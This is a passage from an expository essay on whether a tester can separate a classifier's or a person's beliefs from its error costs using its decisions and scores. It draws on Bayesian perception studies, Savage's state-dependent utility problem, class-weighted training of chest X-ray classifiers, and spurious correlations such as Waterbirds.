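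If the tester knows the limitation, the method still works almost unchanged. For the hurried doctor, the tester calculates the probability of a heart attack given only blood pressure and heart rate, and looks for the point on that scale where the doctor's decision switches. The same formula gives the number of decisions needed, with the density measured on the new scale.

The problem is harder when the decider has an unknown limitation. The doctor may or may not have looked at the heart trace, and the tester has to work this out from the same decisions used to infer the costs. Laidlaw and Russell show that this is possible under an additional condition. Roughly, if rules based on the wrong features come close to matching the doctor's rule at the true cost, they must also come fairly close to matching the rule the doctor would use at a slightly different cost. The tester also needs a larger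 sample. Halving the permitted error doubles the number of decisions needed in the earlier cases, but can quadruple it here. The number also grows with the variety of rules the decider might be using.

This is closer to the position of someone testing a neural network, because Carter and colleagues found networks that rely on features no person would use. But it still requires a list of candidate limitations, and the decider must choose the best rule within one of them. Laidlaw and Russell point out that the cost can't be identified, even with unlimited data, if we assume only that the decider's average loss is close to the minimum. The problem is worse still if there are no restrictions on how a decider can go wrong, which is the case Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers.

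### The tester has to know the beliefs

All of these results assume that both the tester and the decider know how often each kind of case occurs with each correct answer. The tester uses these frequencies to calculate *q*(*x*), and without them can't find the value of *q*(*x*) at which the decision switches.

The two classifiers that both require a likelihood ratio of 4 show what happens when the assumption is false. One picture in five shows a cat, so the tester calculates that a picture with a ratio of 4 has a 50% chance of showing one. Both classifiers switch at that point, so the tester concludes that both have a threshold of 0.5. This is right for the first classifier, but the second has a threshold of 0.8 and a false prior. Collecting more decisions will make the tester more confident in the second estimate without correcting its error of 0.3. Allowing for ignored features wouldn't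 correct it either. With so few cats, the best rule for the second classifier's costs would require a ratio of 16, and the classifier requires only 4 because its prior is false, not because it ignores features.

The assumption matters most when someone uses the estimated costs to judge a person. Laidlaw and Russell propose estimating *c* separately for different groups, such as patients with and without insurance, to test whether a doctor applies the same standard to both. Suppose that 20% of patients in each group are having a heart attack, and that the doctor considers both errors equally bad for everyone but wrongly believes the figure for uninsured patients is 10%. The doctor then treats insured patients when the evidence has a likelihood ratio of at least 4, and uninsured patients only when the ratio is at least 9. The tester would calculate thresholds of 0.50 and 0.69.

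The doctor's false belief about who gets heart attacks makes it look as though the doctor minds unnecessary treatment more than twice as much when the patient is uninsured. Uninsured patients are treated worse whether the cause is the doctor's beliefs or values, and the test has correctly found a difference in the standard of evidence. But it can't establish whether showing the doctor the right statistics would be enough to remove that difference.

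If the beliefs are known, though, clear evidence helps to reveal what a classifier is looking for. A cat classifier that gives a picture a probability of 0.995 will say "yes" at any threshold up to 0.995, so caution can't easily explain a "no". The picture has to be clear to the classifier and not only to the tester, as the hairless cats showed. Because the answer to a clear picture is the same at almost any threshold, such pictures are useless for estimating error costs, and ambiguous ones are more helpful for that.

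### Priors and losses in perception

Researchers who study human perception have the same problem, and they usually can't assume they know people's beliefs, because those beliefs are what they want to find out. A common model treats the brain as a Bayesian observer that combines a noisy measurement with a prior and chooses the response with the lowest expected loss. The researchers estimate the prior by fitting this model to people's responses.

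*A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception* (Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar, 2014) explains why the fit may not be unique. For each possible state of the world, the expected loss contains the product of the state's prior probability, the likelihood of the measurement in that state, and the loss from the chosen response in that state. Each of these terms can be multiplied by its own factor, which may vary from state to state, without changing the best response, as long as the product of the three factors is the same in every state.

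One such change is to double the prior on short intervals and halve the loss from misjudging them. A change in the likelihood can also be offset by a change in the losses. Suppose our first classifier, with its prior of 0.2, exaggerated every likelihood ratio by a factor of two but treated a false "yes" as twice as bad as a false "no". It would need an apparent ratio of 8 to answer "yes", which is a true ratio of 4, so it would give the same answers as before.

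Researchers avoid this problem by restricting the three terms. They may use a theory of sensory noise to fix the likelihood, or pay people according to a known formula and assume that people adopt it as their loss. They may also measure one of the terms in a separate experiment, or under different conditions in the same one. Acerbi and colleagues note that nobody had systematically examined how well these restrictions work, so they developed a way to check this before running an experiment.

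In their method, the researcher chooses the prior, noise and loss of an imaginary observer, then calculates how well, on average, models with other settings would explain that observer's responses. If models with very different priors would explain them almost as well as the true settings do, the planned experiment can't recover the prior, and the researcher should change the design.

They applied this to a task in which people see two flashes and try to reproduce the time between them, which in one condition is between 494 and 847 milliseconds. They compared four designs by simulation. The best design had a probability of 0.79 of recovering the prior more accurately than the other three, and the worst had a probability of 0.02. In one of the designs, the estimates of sensory noise and of noise in the hand movement traded off against each other, and both missed their true values. In a second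 task, which involved judging speed and in which people expect things to move slowly, the reconstructed priors and noise were fairly robust. The mathematical equivalence between priors and losses is always present, but how much it limits what researchers can infer depends on the experiment and on what else they are entitled to assume.

*People's cost functions in sensorimotor decision-making reveal complex effort costs* reanalysed several published experiments, inferring the costs from behaviour instead of assuming them. The best-fitting costs were always asymmetrical, and most included the effort of making the movement. Quadratic costs, under which an error twice as large is four times as bad in either direction, were never the best description. These results are a reason to be suspicious of assuming that losses are quadratic, although that is the most convenient assumption.

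If someone stops short of a distant target to save effort, a researcher who makes the usual assumption of quadratic costs would wrongly infer that the person has a prior favouring nearby targets. In the reanalysis, people's priors were close to the actual frequencies in most of the tasks, although this analysis also had identifiability problems.

### Switching between equivalent pairs

Sohn and Jazayeri (2021) used the equivalence as an experimental tool in *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*. They call different prior–cost pairs metamers if the pairs have the same best policy. The term comes from colour vision, where metamers are lights with different mixtures of wavelengths that look the same.

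Sohn and Jazayeri wanted to distinguish two accounts of how people learn to decide under uncertainty. On the first, a person learns how common each state is (the prior) and how much each error costs, keeps track of the two separately, and combines them to choose a response. On the second, the person finds a good policy by trial and error and never represents the prior or the costs. The two accounts predict the same responses once someone has settled into the best policy, so Sohn and Jazayeri switched people from one pair of prior and cost to a metamer, a different pair with the same best policy, and examined how they reacted to the transition.

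The cat classifiers show why this could work. Suppose a person has learned to detect cats when one picture in five shows a cat and both errors cost the same. The experimenter then changes the task so that half the pictures show cats and a false "yes" costs four times as much as a missed cat. The best policy still requires a likelihood ratio of at least 4 to answer "yes". A person who has learned only a policy has nothing to correct, because the old policy is still the best.

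A person who tracks the prior and the costs separately has to relearn both. If they notice the new frequency first, they will combine a prior of 0.5 with equal costs, and their required ratio will fall to 1 until they learn the new costs. If they notice the new costs first, the ratio will rise to 16 until they learn the new frequency. In either case, they temporarily abandon a policy that was already right, which would be evidence that they represent the prior and the costs separately.

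Sohn and Jazayeri used the method on interval timing and visuomotor rotation, two tasks that researchers had previously explained with Bayesian models. In visuomotor rotation, a cursor moves at an angle to the hand that controls it, and people have to adjust their aim. The results supported the Bayesian account for timing but not for visuomotor rotation. Apparently, good Bayesian performance on a task is not enough to show that people do the task by combining a prior with a cost.

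A disturbance is probably more informative than its absence. A person who updated the prior and the costs at exactly matching rates would keep a required ratio of 4 while moving from one pair to the other, and would look like someone with no internal model. That would take a coincidence, but the absence of a disturbance doesn't rule it out. A disturbance is harder to explain if the person has only a policy, because that policy remained the best one throughout.

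Responses during learning can therefore contain information that settled responses don't. The method still uses only inputs and outputs, provided we count feedback as an input. It can't be applied to a classifier with fixed parameters, because that classifier would keep its old policy after the switch, whatever had produced it. It might be applied to one that keeps learning from its owners' corrections. For any system that acquired its policy by trial and error, there may be no fact about which prior and costs it really has, and all the rows of the table above would then describe it equally well.

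### When the value of a prize depends on the state

Error costs and beliefs are hard to separate because each kind of error can happen in only one state. A false "yes" can happen only when there is no cat, and a false "no" only when there is one. The probability of a state is therefore always multiplied by the cost of the error in that state. Economists had the same problem when they tried to infer people's beliefs from the bets they accept.

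The idea of inferring beliefs from bets goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, and Leonard Savage gave it its best-known form in 1954. If someone will pay at most $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains, they presumably think the probability of rain is about 30%, ignoring any general dislike of risk. But this inference assumes that $100 is worth the same to them whether or not it rains. If it isn't, their utility is state-dependent, and the price they will pay reflects both their belief and the value of money to them in each state.

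In *Belief identification by proxy*, Tsakas (2023) adapts an example that Savage discussed with the game theorist Robert Aumann. A man is paralysed by Guillain–Barré syndrome and may or may not recover within a year. His wife can buy insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he remains paralysed. She is indifferent between buying it and not.

If she buys it, she gains $90,000 if he stays paralysed and loses $10,000 if he recovers. Assume that each extra dollar is worth the same to her as the last, within either state. Her indifference then means that

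(probability of paralysis) × (value of a dollar if paralysed) × 90,000 = (probability of recovery) × (value of a dollar if recovered) × 10,000

If a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not her husband recovers, she gives recovery a probability of 0.90. But she loves him and would much rather have money that they can spend together. If a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her when he has recovered, the same indifference means she gives recovery a probability of only 0.10, so her decision about insurance is consistent with both probabilities.

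Observing more of a person's choices between bets won't separate her beliefs from her utilities, because any set of choices that fits one combination of the two also fits others. Suppose we replace her probability for each state with any other positive probability, and multiply her utility in that state by the old probability divided by the new one. Every bet keeps the same expected utility, so she makes the same choices. Tsakas quotes Savage's reply to Aumann, in which Savage admitted that "the problem is serious" but said he would live with it until something better came along.

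Even if her preferences are the same in both states, we can't conclude that her utility doesn't depend on the state. Suppose she prefers $200 to $100 whether or not her husband recovers, and ranks lotteries over money the same way in both states. Then her choices fit a description in which her utility doesn't depend on the state, but they also fit infinitely many in which it does. For example, she could care about the prizes 81 times as much in one state as in the other and still rank them identically in both.

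For some purposes this doesn't matter. An insurance company that only wants to predict which policies she will buy can use any description that fits, but someone who wants to predict whether she will book a holiday for two next summer needs to know what she actually believes.

Paying people for accurate forecasts doesn't avoid the difficulty. A proper scoring rule rewards honest reports, but as Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, points out, choosing a report under such a rule is choosing one bet from a menu. Suppose a supporter of the Democratic Party thinks that its candidate has a 50% chance of winning an election, and would enjoy a prize twice as much if the candidate won. Under the quadratic version of the rule, with a better report giving a better chance of the prize, her best report is 67%. This is also the best report for someone who believes the chance is 67%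 and doesn't care who wins. When Democrats and Republicans report very different probabilities, some of the gap may therefore come from what they would like to happen. (Whether a classifier's score is an honest report of its belief is a separate question, with evidence of its own.)

### Ways of recovering the belief

Most economists have dealt with the problem by assuming that utility doesn't depend on the state. This is reasonable for a bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn, since nobody cares about the colour apart from the bet. It is least reasonable in areas such as health, court verdicts and elections, where beliefs tend to matter most.

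Other solutions, several of which Tsakas describes, need information beyond ordinary bets. Beginning in 1961, Jacques Drèze considered people who can influence which state occurs. If the wife's care affects her husband's chances, the effort she makes under different insurance policies indicates how much better one outcome is for her than the other. This assumes that she has some influence, so it can't be used for facts that are already settled, such as whether an animal in an existing photograph is a cat.

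Edi Karni and colleagues proposed asking people to choose between bets under probabilities that the researcher stipulates. The wife would say what she would choose if the probability of recovery were one half. With her beliefs fixed, the researcher can infer her utilities from her answers, and then her real beliefs from her real choices. But the researcher has to trust what she says about an imaginary situation. In 1999 Karni suggested a different method that uses real payments, and its estimate approaches her true belief as the payments become arbitrarily large. The method assumes that the value she places on the states themselves is limited, so that enough money can outweigh it. It is also ruinously expensive unless the payments are hypothetical, in which case the researcher again has to trust her answers.

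Karni and Jean-Yves Jaffray developed a method that first measures any hidden payments that depend on the state, and then elicits beliefs in the usual way. It suits someone with a private bet on the election, but not someone who simply cares who wins. Jay Lu's more recent approach is to give people different information and observe how the frequencies of their choices change. Tsakas considers it very promising, although it may need a lot of data.

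Tsakas's solution is to ask about something else, which he calls a proxy. Suppose the husband enters a trial in which he has a 50% chance of receiving a new drug and otherwise receives a placebo. His wife doesn't know which he received. She cares a great deal whether he recovers, but once that is known, she doesn't care whether he had the drug. The researcher can offer her some bets on whether he had the drug that apply only if he recovers, and others that apply only if he doesn't. Within each set, his health is fixed, so a dollar is worth the same to her whichever way the bet turns out.

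Suppose these bets show that she gives the drug a probability of 0.80 if he recovers and 0.40 if he stays paralysed. Her overall probability for the drug has to be 0.50, because she knows how the trial works. If *r* is her probability that he recovers, then 0.80*r* + 0.40(1 − *r*) = 0.50, so *r* = 0.25. This determines her belief about every combination:

| | Recovers | Stays paralysed |
|---|---|---|
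| Drug | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 |

A placebo doesn't change his chances of recovery, so her original belief that he would recover equals her probability of recovery given the placebo, which is 0.05/0.50, or 0.10. Given that belief, her insurance decision shows that a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers as if he doesn't. The conventional assumption would have put her belief at 0.90.

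The method has four conditions. First, she must have no stake in the proxy once the main question is settled, but she would have one if the drug had unpleasant side effects. Second, some result of the proxy, here the placebo, must leave her original belief unchanged. Third, she must accept the stated odds. Fourth, she must think that the proxy and the main question are related, since otherwise her two conditional probabilities would be equal and the equation would have no unique solution. Ordinary choices can test the fourth condition if the first holds. They can sometimes refute the other three but never confirm them, so Tsakas compares the proxy to an instrumental variable in statistics, which replaces an implausible assumption with a more defensible one.

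The result is also sensitive to those assumptions. If she privately suspected that her husband had a 60% chance of getting the drug, the same two conditional probabilities would mean that her original belief in his recovery was 0.25, but the researcher would still report 0.10. A small error in one of the elicited probabilities can also change the result. If the bets gave a probability of 0.45 instead of 0.40 that he got the drug, given that he stays paralysed, the researcher would calculate her original belief as about 0.06.

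In his earlier paper, Tsakas sought a weaker result, which required only one extra choice. After the Democrat reports her probability, the researcher offers her a choice between two lotteries, each decided by a coin toss. In the first, either she wins a prize and the researcher donates to the Democratic campaign, or neither happens. In the second, exactly one of the two happens. The donation makes a Democratic victory slightly more likely. If she values the prize more when her candidate wins, she will choose the first lottery because she wants the prize and the donation to come together. The same preference leads her to report too high a probability.

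Choosing the first lottery therefore shows that her report was above her real belief, choosing the second shows that it was below, and indifference shows that it was accurate. The researcher doesn't need to know how much the donation helps, only that she thinks it does. However, a preference for one lottery shows only the direction of the misreporting, not its size.

None of these methods transfers directly to an image classifier that only answers "yes" or "no" about cats, because it makes one kind of choice and the tester can't offer it a bet on anything else. A system that can answer arbitrary questions and respond to stated rewards could at least take part in such an experiment, if there were reason to think it valued the rewards.

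## Recovering beliefs from a trained classifier's scores

A yes-or-no answer leaves out most of the information in the score behind it. When a classifier-controlled cat flap stays shut, its owner learns only that the score was below the cut-off. The owner could tell a 0.49 from a 0.02 if the flap also displayed the score. Scores are outputs, so a tester who reads them is still running a behavioural test.

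A classifier's score may differ from its belief even if the score lies between 0 and 1, like a probability. Whether the two match depends on how the developer trained the classifier, and especially on the loss function. If they match, the tester can tell whether a "no" came from a low belief or a high threshold.

### When the best score is the belief

Suppose a classifier's belief that a picture shows a cat is *q*, and it gives the picture a score of *s*. Under the logarithmic loss, its expected loss is

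−*q* ln *s* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *s*)

Raising *s* reduces the first term at a rate of *q*/*s* and increases the second at a rate of (1 − *q*)/(1 − *s*). These rates are equal when *s* = *q*, and every other score has a higher expected loss. A loss function with this property for every possible belief is called a strictly proper scoring rule. Squared error is another example.

Some sensible-looking losses don't have this property. If the loss is the distance between the score and the correct answer (1 for a cat, 0 otherwise), the expected loss is *q*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *q*)*s*. This is a straight line in *s*, so the best score is 0 or 1. A classifier that was 60% confident of a cat would do best to give a score of 1, and a tester who took that score for its belief would think it was certain.

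A proper scoring rule only determines which score would be best for a given belief. Whether a trained classifier's scores can be read as probabilities depends on their calibration, which has to be tested. Scores are calibrated if 70% of the pictures with a score of 0.7 show cats, and likewise for every other score. *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2022) notes that early, simple neural networks were well calibrated, but that there is evidence that deep networks tend to be overconfident. It also cites Minderer and colleagues' 2021 comparison of 180 image classifiers, in which the most accurate recent models were well calibrated.

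A classifier's scores can be well calibrated without being very informative. If half the pictures in a collection show cats, a classifier that gives every picture a score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. A far more useful classifier, which gives half the pictures 0.2 and the other half 0.8, is also perfectly calibrated if cats make up 20% of the first group and 80% of the second.

### What class weights do to a score

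Pneumonia is rare in collections of chest X-rays, and missing it can be fatal. Developers therefore often multiply the loss on positive cases by a class weight, *w*, so that a missed case of pneumonia counts *w* times as much as a false alarm. The expected loss becomes

−*wq* ln *s* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *s*)

The two rates of change are now *wq*/*s* and (1 − *q*)/(1 − *s*). Setting them equal and solving for *s* gives the best score:

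*s* = *wq*/(*wq* + 1 − *q*)

In terms of odds, the weight simply multiplies the odds by *w*. The table shows the best score for several beliefs.

| Belief | Score if *w* = 1 | Score if *w* = 9 | Score if *w* = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 8% | 50% |
| 5% | 5% | 32% | 84% |
| 20% | 20% | 69% | 96% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% | 99% |

With a weight of 99, a classifier that gives pneumonia a probability of 5% should output a score of about 84%, because any other score would have a higher expected loss. The score differs from the classifier's belief because it also reflects the weight, which represents how bad one kind of error is relative to the other. If the developer uses a cut-off of 0.5, the classifier will answer "yes" whenever its belief is at least 1/(1 + *w*), or 1% in this case.

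Every belief still has its own score, so the weighting hasn't destroyed any information. Someone who knows the weight can recover the belief by rearranging the formula:

*q* = *s*/(*s* + *w*(1 − *s*))

For a score of 84%, this gives a belief of 5% if the weight was 99, 37% if it was 9, and 84% if there was no extra weight. Every other belief strictly between 0 and 1 also fits some weight, so a tester who has only the score can't tell which belief the classifier holds.

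### A test on chest X-rays

The formula assumes that a classifier outputs the best score for its belief, but a trained network might not. Caplin and colleagues tested this by modelling the network as a decision-maker that receives a signal about the X-ray, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and then picks the score with the lowest expected loss. This is an "as if" model, meaning that it can fit the scores even if nothing in the network corresponds to these steps.

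Researchers can test the model by taking all the X-rays that received a certain score and calculating the total loss if they had all received some other score instead. If the original score was the best response to what the network had learned, this change can't lower the total loss. Caplin and colleagues call scores with this property loss-calibrated, and they prove that the property holds exactly when the model can reproduce the scores.

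For example, suppose the weight is 99 and 5% of the X-rays that score 84% show pneumonia. These scores are loss-calibrated. If 10% of these X-rays showed pneumonia instead, a score of about 92% would have produced a lower loss, so the network would not have made the best use of its information. We can therefore check for loss-calibration by converting the scores with the inverse formula and checking whether the results are calibrated in the ordinary sense.

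The researchers used ChestX-ray14, a collection of 112,120 frontal chest X-rays with synthetic labels for fourteen diseases. Fewer than 2% had the label for pneumonia. They trained a 121-layer network to detect it with weights equivalent to 1, 9 and 99. To reduce the effect of chance in training, they trained 400 networks for each weight on different splits of the data and averaged each X-ray's scores from the 80 networks that had it in their test set. They then sorted the X-rays into ten groups by score and compared each group's scores with its rate of pneumonia.

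Without extra weight, the scores were close to the actual rates. With a weight of 9 they were too high, and with a weight of 99 they were higher still, in both cases by about as much as the formula predicts. Applying the inverse formula made the scores match the rates closely again.

The researchers judged the fit from graphs and called this evidence suggestive. They think that averaging many networks probably explains why the corrected scores were calibrated, so the formula might work less well on the single network that a tester is likely to have. The result also applies to groups of X-rays, so a belief of 5% means that about 5% of the X-rays with that score carry the label "pneumonia".

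### Learning and choosing

The weight affects how the classifier turns a belief into a score. It is also part of the loss that adjusts every parameter during training, so it might change what the network learns to recognise. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes choosing, the step from a belief to a score, from learning, the process that determines which beliefs the classifier can form.

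Developers often assume that weighting errors by how serious they are during training will help with both. To test this, the researchers trained some networks with a weighted loss, in which one class counted 99 times as much as any other. They trained others without weights and applied the weights to the finished scores, using a version of the formula above for several classes. They then compared the two groups on new pictures using the weighted loss, which should have favoured the networks trained on it.

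One network classified 91,324 chest X-rays, each with a single label, which could be "no finding". A vision transformer, which is a different kind of network, classified small photographs from the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 collections. For the photographs, the researchers gave extra weight to the hardest class, cats in CIFAR-10 and maple trees in CIFAR-100. The table gives the average weighted loss over five runs.

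| Class with extra weight | Trained with the weights | Weights applied afterwards | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4% |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1% |
| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27% |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15% |

Leaving the weights out of training gave a lower weighted loss in every case. Except for infiltration, even the worst run without weights beat the best run with them. In the pneumonia task, however, networks trained without weights did worse than the weighted ones when their scores weren't adjusted for the weights afterwards.

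The effect on decisions was smaller. A measure of how well the final labels met the weighted objective rose from 0.292 to 0.309 for pneumonia, but only from 0.988 to 0.989 for cats, and it didn't change for cardiomegaly or infiltration. This is to be expected, because a score can improve a great deal without crossing the cut-off that would change the label.

According to Autor and colleagues, training on a heavily weighted objective can make a network worse at that objective because the weighting reduces the reward for learning. Suppose half the pictures in a set show cats, and a network could learn to use ear shape to divide the set into two equal groups, one with 20% cats and the other with 80%. Without weights, learning this would change the network's scores from 50% for every picture to 20% for one group and 80% for the other, and its average loss would fall from 0.69 to 0.50.

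With a weight of 99, the best score is 99% before the network learns about ears. Afterwards it is 96% for one group and 99.7% for the other. Because the scores change so little, the loss falls only from 0.056 to 0.048, with the two weights scaled to average 1 to keep the losses comparable. The ears are as informative as before, but learning to use them reduces the loss by less than a twentieth as much.

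This explanation fits an earlier experiment by three of the same researchers. In *Modeling Machine Learning*, Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025) varied the loss used to train a pneumonia classifier. They tested the common view that training picks, from a fixed set of possibilities, whatever minimises the loss. The results deviated systematically from that view. The loss affected the classifier's learning as it would affect the learning of a person who found it costly and stopped when the benefit was too small. The working-paper version calls this cost of learning a "pseudo-cost", because it may not correspond to any real expense such as computing time.

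The size of the effect calls for caution. Autor and colleagues published their results as a working paper, without peer review. They compared the networks at the points where each performed best on the test pictures, and a developer couldn't identify those points in advance. They mention that in related work with only two classes, pneumonia and no pneumonia, the effect was statistically significant but small in practice.

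If the effect is real, though, a classifier's values help determine its beliefs. Two developers could train the same kind of network on the same pictures with different loss weights, and get classifiers that disagree about how likely a particular X-ray is to show pneumonia. Both could be calibrated after correction, because calibration doesn't measure how much a classifier has learned. The inverse formula recovers the belief a classifier formed under its own training loss, which may differ from the belief it would have formed under another.

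### Keeping costs out of training

Autor and colleagues' experiments show that weighting can backfire for a particular set of costs. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) asks when it is better to leave costs out of training, regardless of the later decision. He calls this approach separation, which means training with a strictly proper scoring rule to get good probabilities, then applying the costs when making the decision.

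In Gans's model, training determines how far a classifier's beliefs spread out from the base rate. If one patient in five is ill, a classifier that has learned nothing gives every patient a 20% probability of illness, and a perfect one gives each patient 0% or 100%. More spread lowers the expected loss but takes more data, capacity or training time. Under his conditions, embedding costs in the loss makes extra spread less valuable but no easier to achieve, so training stops at beliefs closer to the base rate.

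Beliefs with less spread are never better for someone who uses them optimally, for the same reason that a less informative experiment in Blackwell's sense is never better. Suppose a missed illness is nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, so the doctor should treat anyone whose probability of illness is at least 10%. Unweighted training produces a classifier that gives half of 1,000 patients a probability of 4% and the other half 36%. The doctor treats only the second half, missing 20 ill patients and treating 320 healthy ones. If each unnecessary treatment counts as 1, the total harm is 20 × 9 + 320 = 500.

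Suppose weighted training produces beliefs of 12% and 28%. The average is still 20%, but both beliefs are above the threshold, so the doctor treats everyone, including 800 healthy patients, for a total loss of 800. Adjusting the cut-off wouldn't help, because the classifier now gives some low-risk patients the same score as high-risk ones.

Gans also compares two proper scoring rules, the logarithmic loss and squared error. For a fixed scale of losses, the logarithmic loss rewards extra spread more, so under his conditions it leads to more informative beliefs. A developer who includes no costs therefore still influences what the classifier learns by choosing one proper rule over another.

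The conclusion depends on several conditions that some common methods violate. Gans shows that embedding costs in class weights reduces the value of extra spread at every belief only if neither weight exceeds 1. If the weights have a ratio of 99 to 1 and average 1, the larger is 1.98, and the weighting reduces the incentive to learn for beliefs above 1% but increases it for beliefs below 1%. A classifier for a very rare disease might therefore learn more with weights than without them. Pneumonia made up about 0.3% of the training pictures in Autor and colleagues' X-ray task, so the simple explanation is more convincing for their results on cats than for their results on X-rays.

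Weighted training might also teach a classifier to make finer distinctions among low-risk patients and coarser ones among high-risk patients. Neither set of beliefs would be more informative overall, and the better set would depend on the decision. Gans assumes that this doesn't happen. His comparison can also fail if the doctor has other information, such as a blood test, because a classifier that is more informative on its own might add less to the blood test result.

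A different problem arises if people find probabilities hard to use. Gans cites a study of radiologists who overrode confident AI predictions with less accurate judgements of their own, even though they knew the predictions were well calibrated. He models this difficulty as a penalty that rises with the amount of information a person has to process. Weighting errors during training is then better if the effort it saves is worth more than the information it loses. This assumes that users have to work with the scores exactly as the classifier produces them. But a developer could keep the unweighted training and show users a few risk categories or a recommendation, which might save the effort without losing what the classifier has learned.

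### Scores without the training loss

A tester who doesn't know the training loss might try to work out the weight from labelled pictures. If only 5% of the pictures that score 84% show cats, and the other scores are too high in the same way, correcting for a weight of 99 would make them all calibrated. Autor and colleagues compare this to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a system's goals from its behaviour.

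However, the calculation assumes that the classifier's beliefs are right on average and that the weight explains the gap. Caplin and colleagues build this assumption into their model by setting the classifier's prior equal to the actual frequency of each label. Without it, the equivalence between priors and costs from the previous section applies to scores too. The classifier might have no extra weight and really give these pictures an 84% chance of showing a cat, because its prior is too high.

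Looking at the training record may not resolve this. A developer can include each cat picture 99 times instead of giving it a weight of 99, and the total loss is the same. Caplin and colleagues point out that the same formula corrects the scores in both cases, although it is usually explained as correcting a false prior when pictures are repeated and as removing the effect of the error costs when they are weighted. In practice, training may produce different parameters under the two procedures. But if the parameters were the same, it would be hard to see why one copy of the program should believe "cat" to degree 0.84 and the other only to degree 0.05.

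With some losses, a tester can't recover a classifier's beliefs from its scores even if the tester knows the loss exactly. Suppose a classifier gives separate scores for cats, dogs and foxes, but its loss treats "dog" and "fox" as equally good answers for either animal. Its best scores then depend only on the probability of a cat. If that probability is 50%, all three scores are one third, whether the classifier considers a dog or a fox more likely. Autor and colleagues prove that beliefs are recoverable if the table of values for each answer in each case has a matrix inverse, which this table lacks. A tester with labelled pictures could still measure how often each animal receives those scores, but that would give an average over the classifier's different possible beliefs.

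The method works for the mistaken and cautious cat classifiers from the first section if the tester knows the loss. The mistaken classifier had a belief of 0.2 and counted both kinds of error equally. The cautious one had a belief of 0.7 and counted a false "yes" nine times as heavily as a false "no". If each developer had built those costs into training, the scores would be 0.20 and 0.21, which look like the same belief and both produce a "no" at a cut-off of 0.5. A tester who accepts the "as if" model and knows that the weights were 1 and one ninth can use the inverse formula to recover the beliefs of 0.2 and 0.7. But the weights come from the training record, so this is no longer a purely behavioural test.

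## Targets that agree on every input tried

Someone who knows the training loss can convert a score of 0.21 into a belief of 0.7, but this doesn't show what the belief is about. If every cat in the training pictures sat on a sofa, the 0.7 may be the classifier's probability that the picture contains a sofa.

People call targets that agree on every input tried "perfectly correlated", and the phrase covers three different situations. In the simplest, two targets agree on the inputs seen so far. If every cat in the training pictures was indoors, "cat" and "indoors" fit equally well, but a picture of a cat outdoors can separate them. The second is harder, because the two properties coincide in everything that exists, as in the philosopher W. V. Quine's example of creatures with hearts and creatures with kidneys. No photograph of a real animal would separate these, so the tester would have to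 make an artificial input. The LessWrong commenter meant a third situation, in which a cat classifier wants to say "yes" exactly when it believes "cat". These are two states of one classifier, and any picture that changes one also changes the other.

### Cats photographed only indoors

Suppose every cat in the training pictures was indoors and everything else was outdoors. At least four targets fit the labels perfectly.

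| Target | Cat indoors | Cat outdoors | Empty room | Empty garden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | yes | yes | no | no |
| Indoors | yes | no | yes | no |
| Cat indoors | yes | no | no | no |
| Cat, or anything indoors | yes | yes | yes | no |

Every training picture was of a kind shown in the first or last column, where the four targets agree. If the classifier makes no mistakes, one picture of a cat outdoors and one of an empty room are enough to tell all four targets apart.

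Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) state the general point in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. They consider all classifiers whose expected loss on pictures like the training pictures is at most some small number ε. Any two of these classifiers give nearly identical answers to such pictures, so new pictures from the same source can't show which one we have. A hundred more pictures of indoor cats would not change the odds that the classifier's target is "cat" rather than "indoors". The better-evidence test fails for the same reason, because a sharper picture of a cat on a sofa also shows the sofa more sharply.

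A picture of a cat outdoors changes the odds between the two targets. With the earlier error rates, a "yes" favours cats over indoor scenes as the target by 18 to 1. But a cat classifier trained without pictures of cats on grass may miss outdoor cats more often than usual. If it misses 60% of them, a "yes" still favours cats by 8 to 1, while a "no" favours indoor scenes by only 1.6 to 1. A "yes" to an unusual picture is therefore much more informative than a "no".

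Varied inputs help only if the misleading cue varies among them. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) studies learning from several environments, such as different hospitals or houses, and uses γ to measure how differently they shift the misleading cue. If γ is 0, it can be impossible to identify the true cue even with unlimited data. If γ is positive and the shifts vary in enough directions, a learner can recover the true cue. In one structured case, the number of examples needed is proportional to 1/γ², so halving γ quadruples the data required. Our tester likewise gains nothing by using indoor cats from ten houses instead of one, because all the cats are still indoors.

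### Birds on the wrong background

Real collections contain many pairs like this. Most of the ImageNet pictures labelled "tench" show a fisherman holding the fish. Researchers often study the problem under controlled conditions with Waterbirds, a dataset from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). Each picture combines a bird from one photograph collection with a background from another, and the classifier labels the bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the standard training set, the background matches the bird in all but 240 of the 4,795 pictures, a match rate of about 95%. Researchers usually report accuracy for the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

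Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a ResNet-50 on each of several versions of the data. They tested each network on birds with backgrounds and on the same kinds of bird against plain grey.

| Training pictures | Worst-group accuracy with backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
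| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

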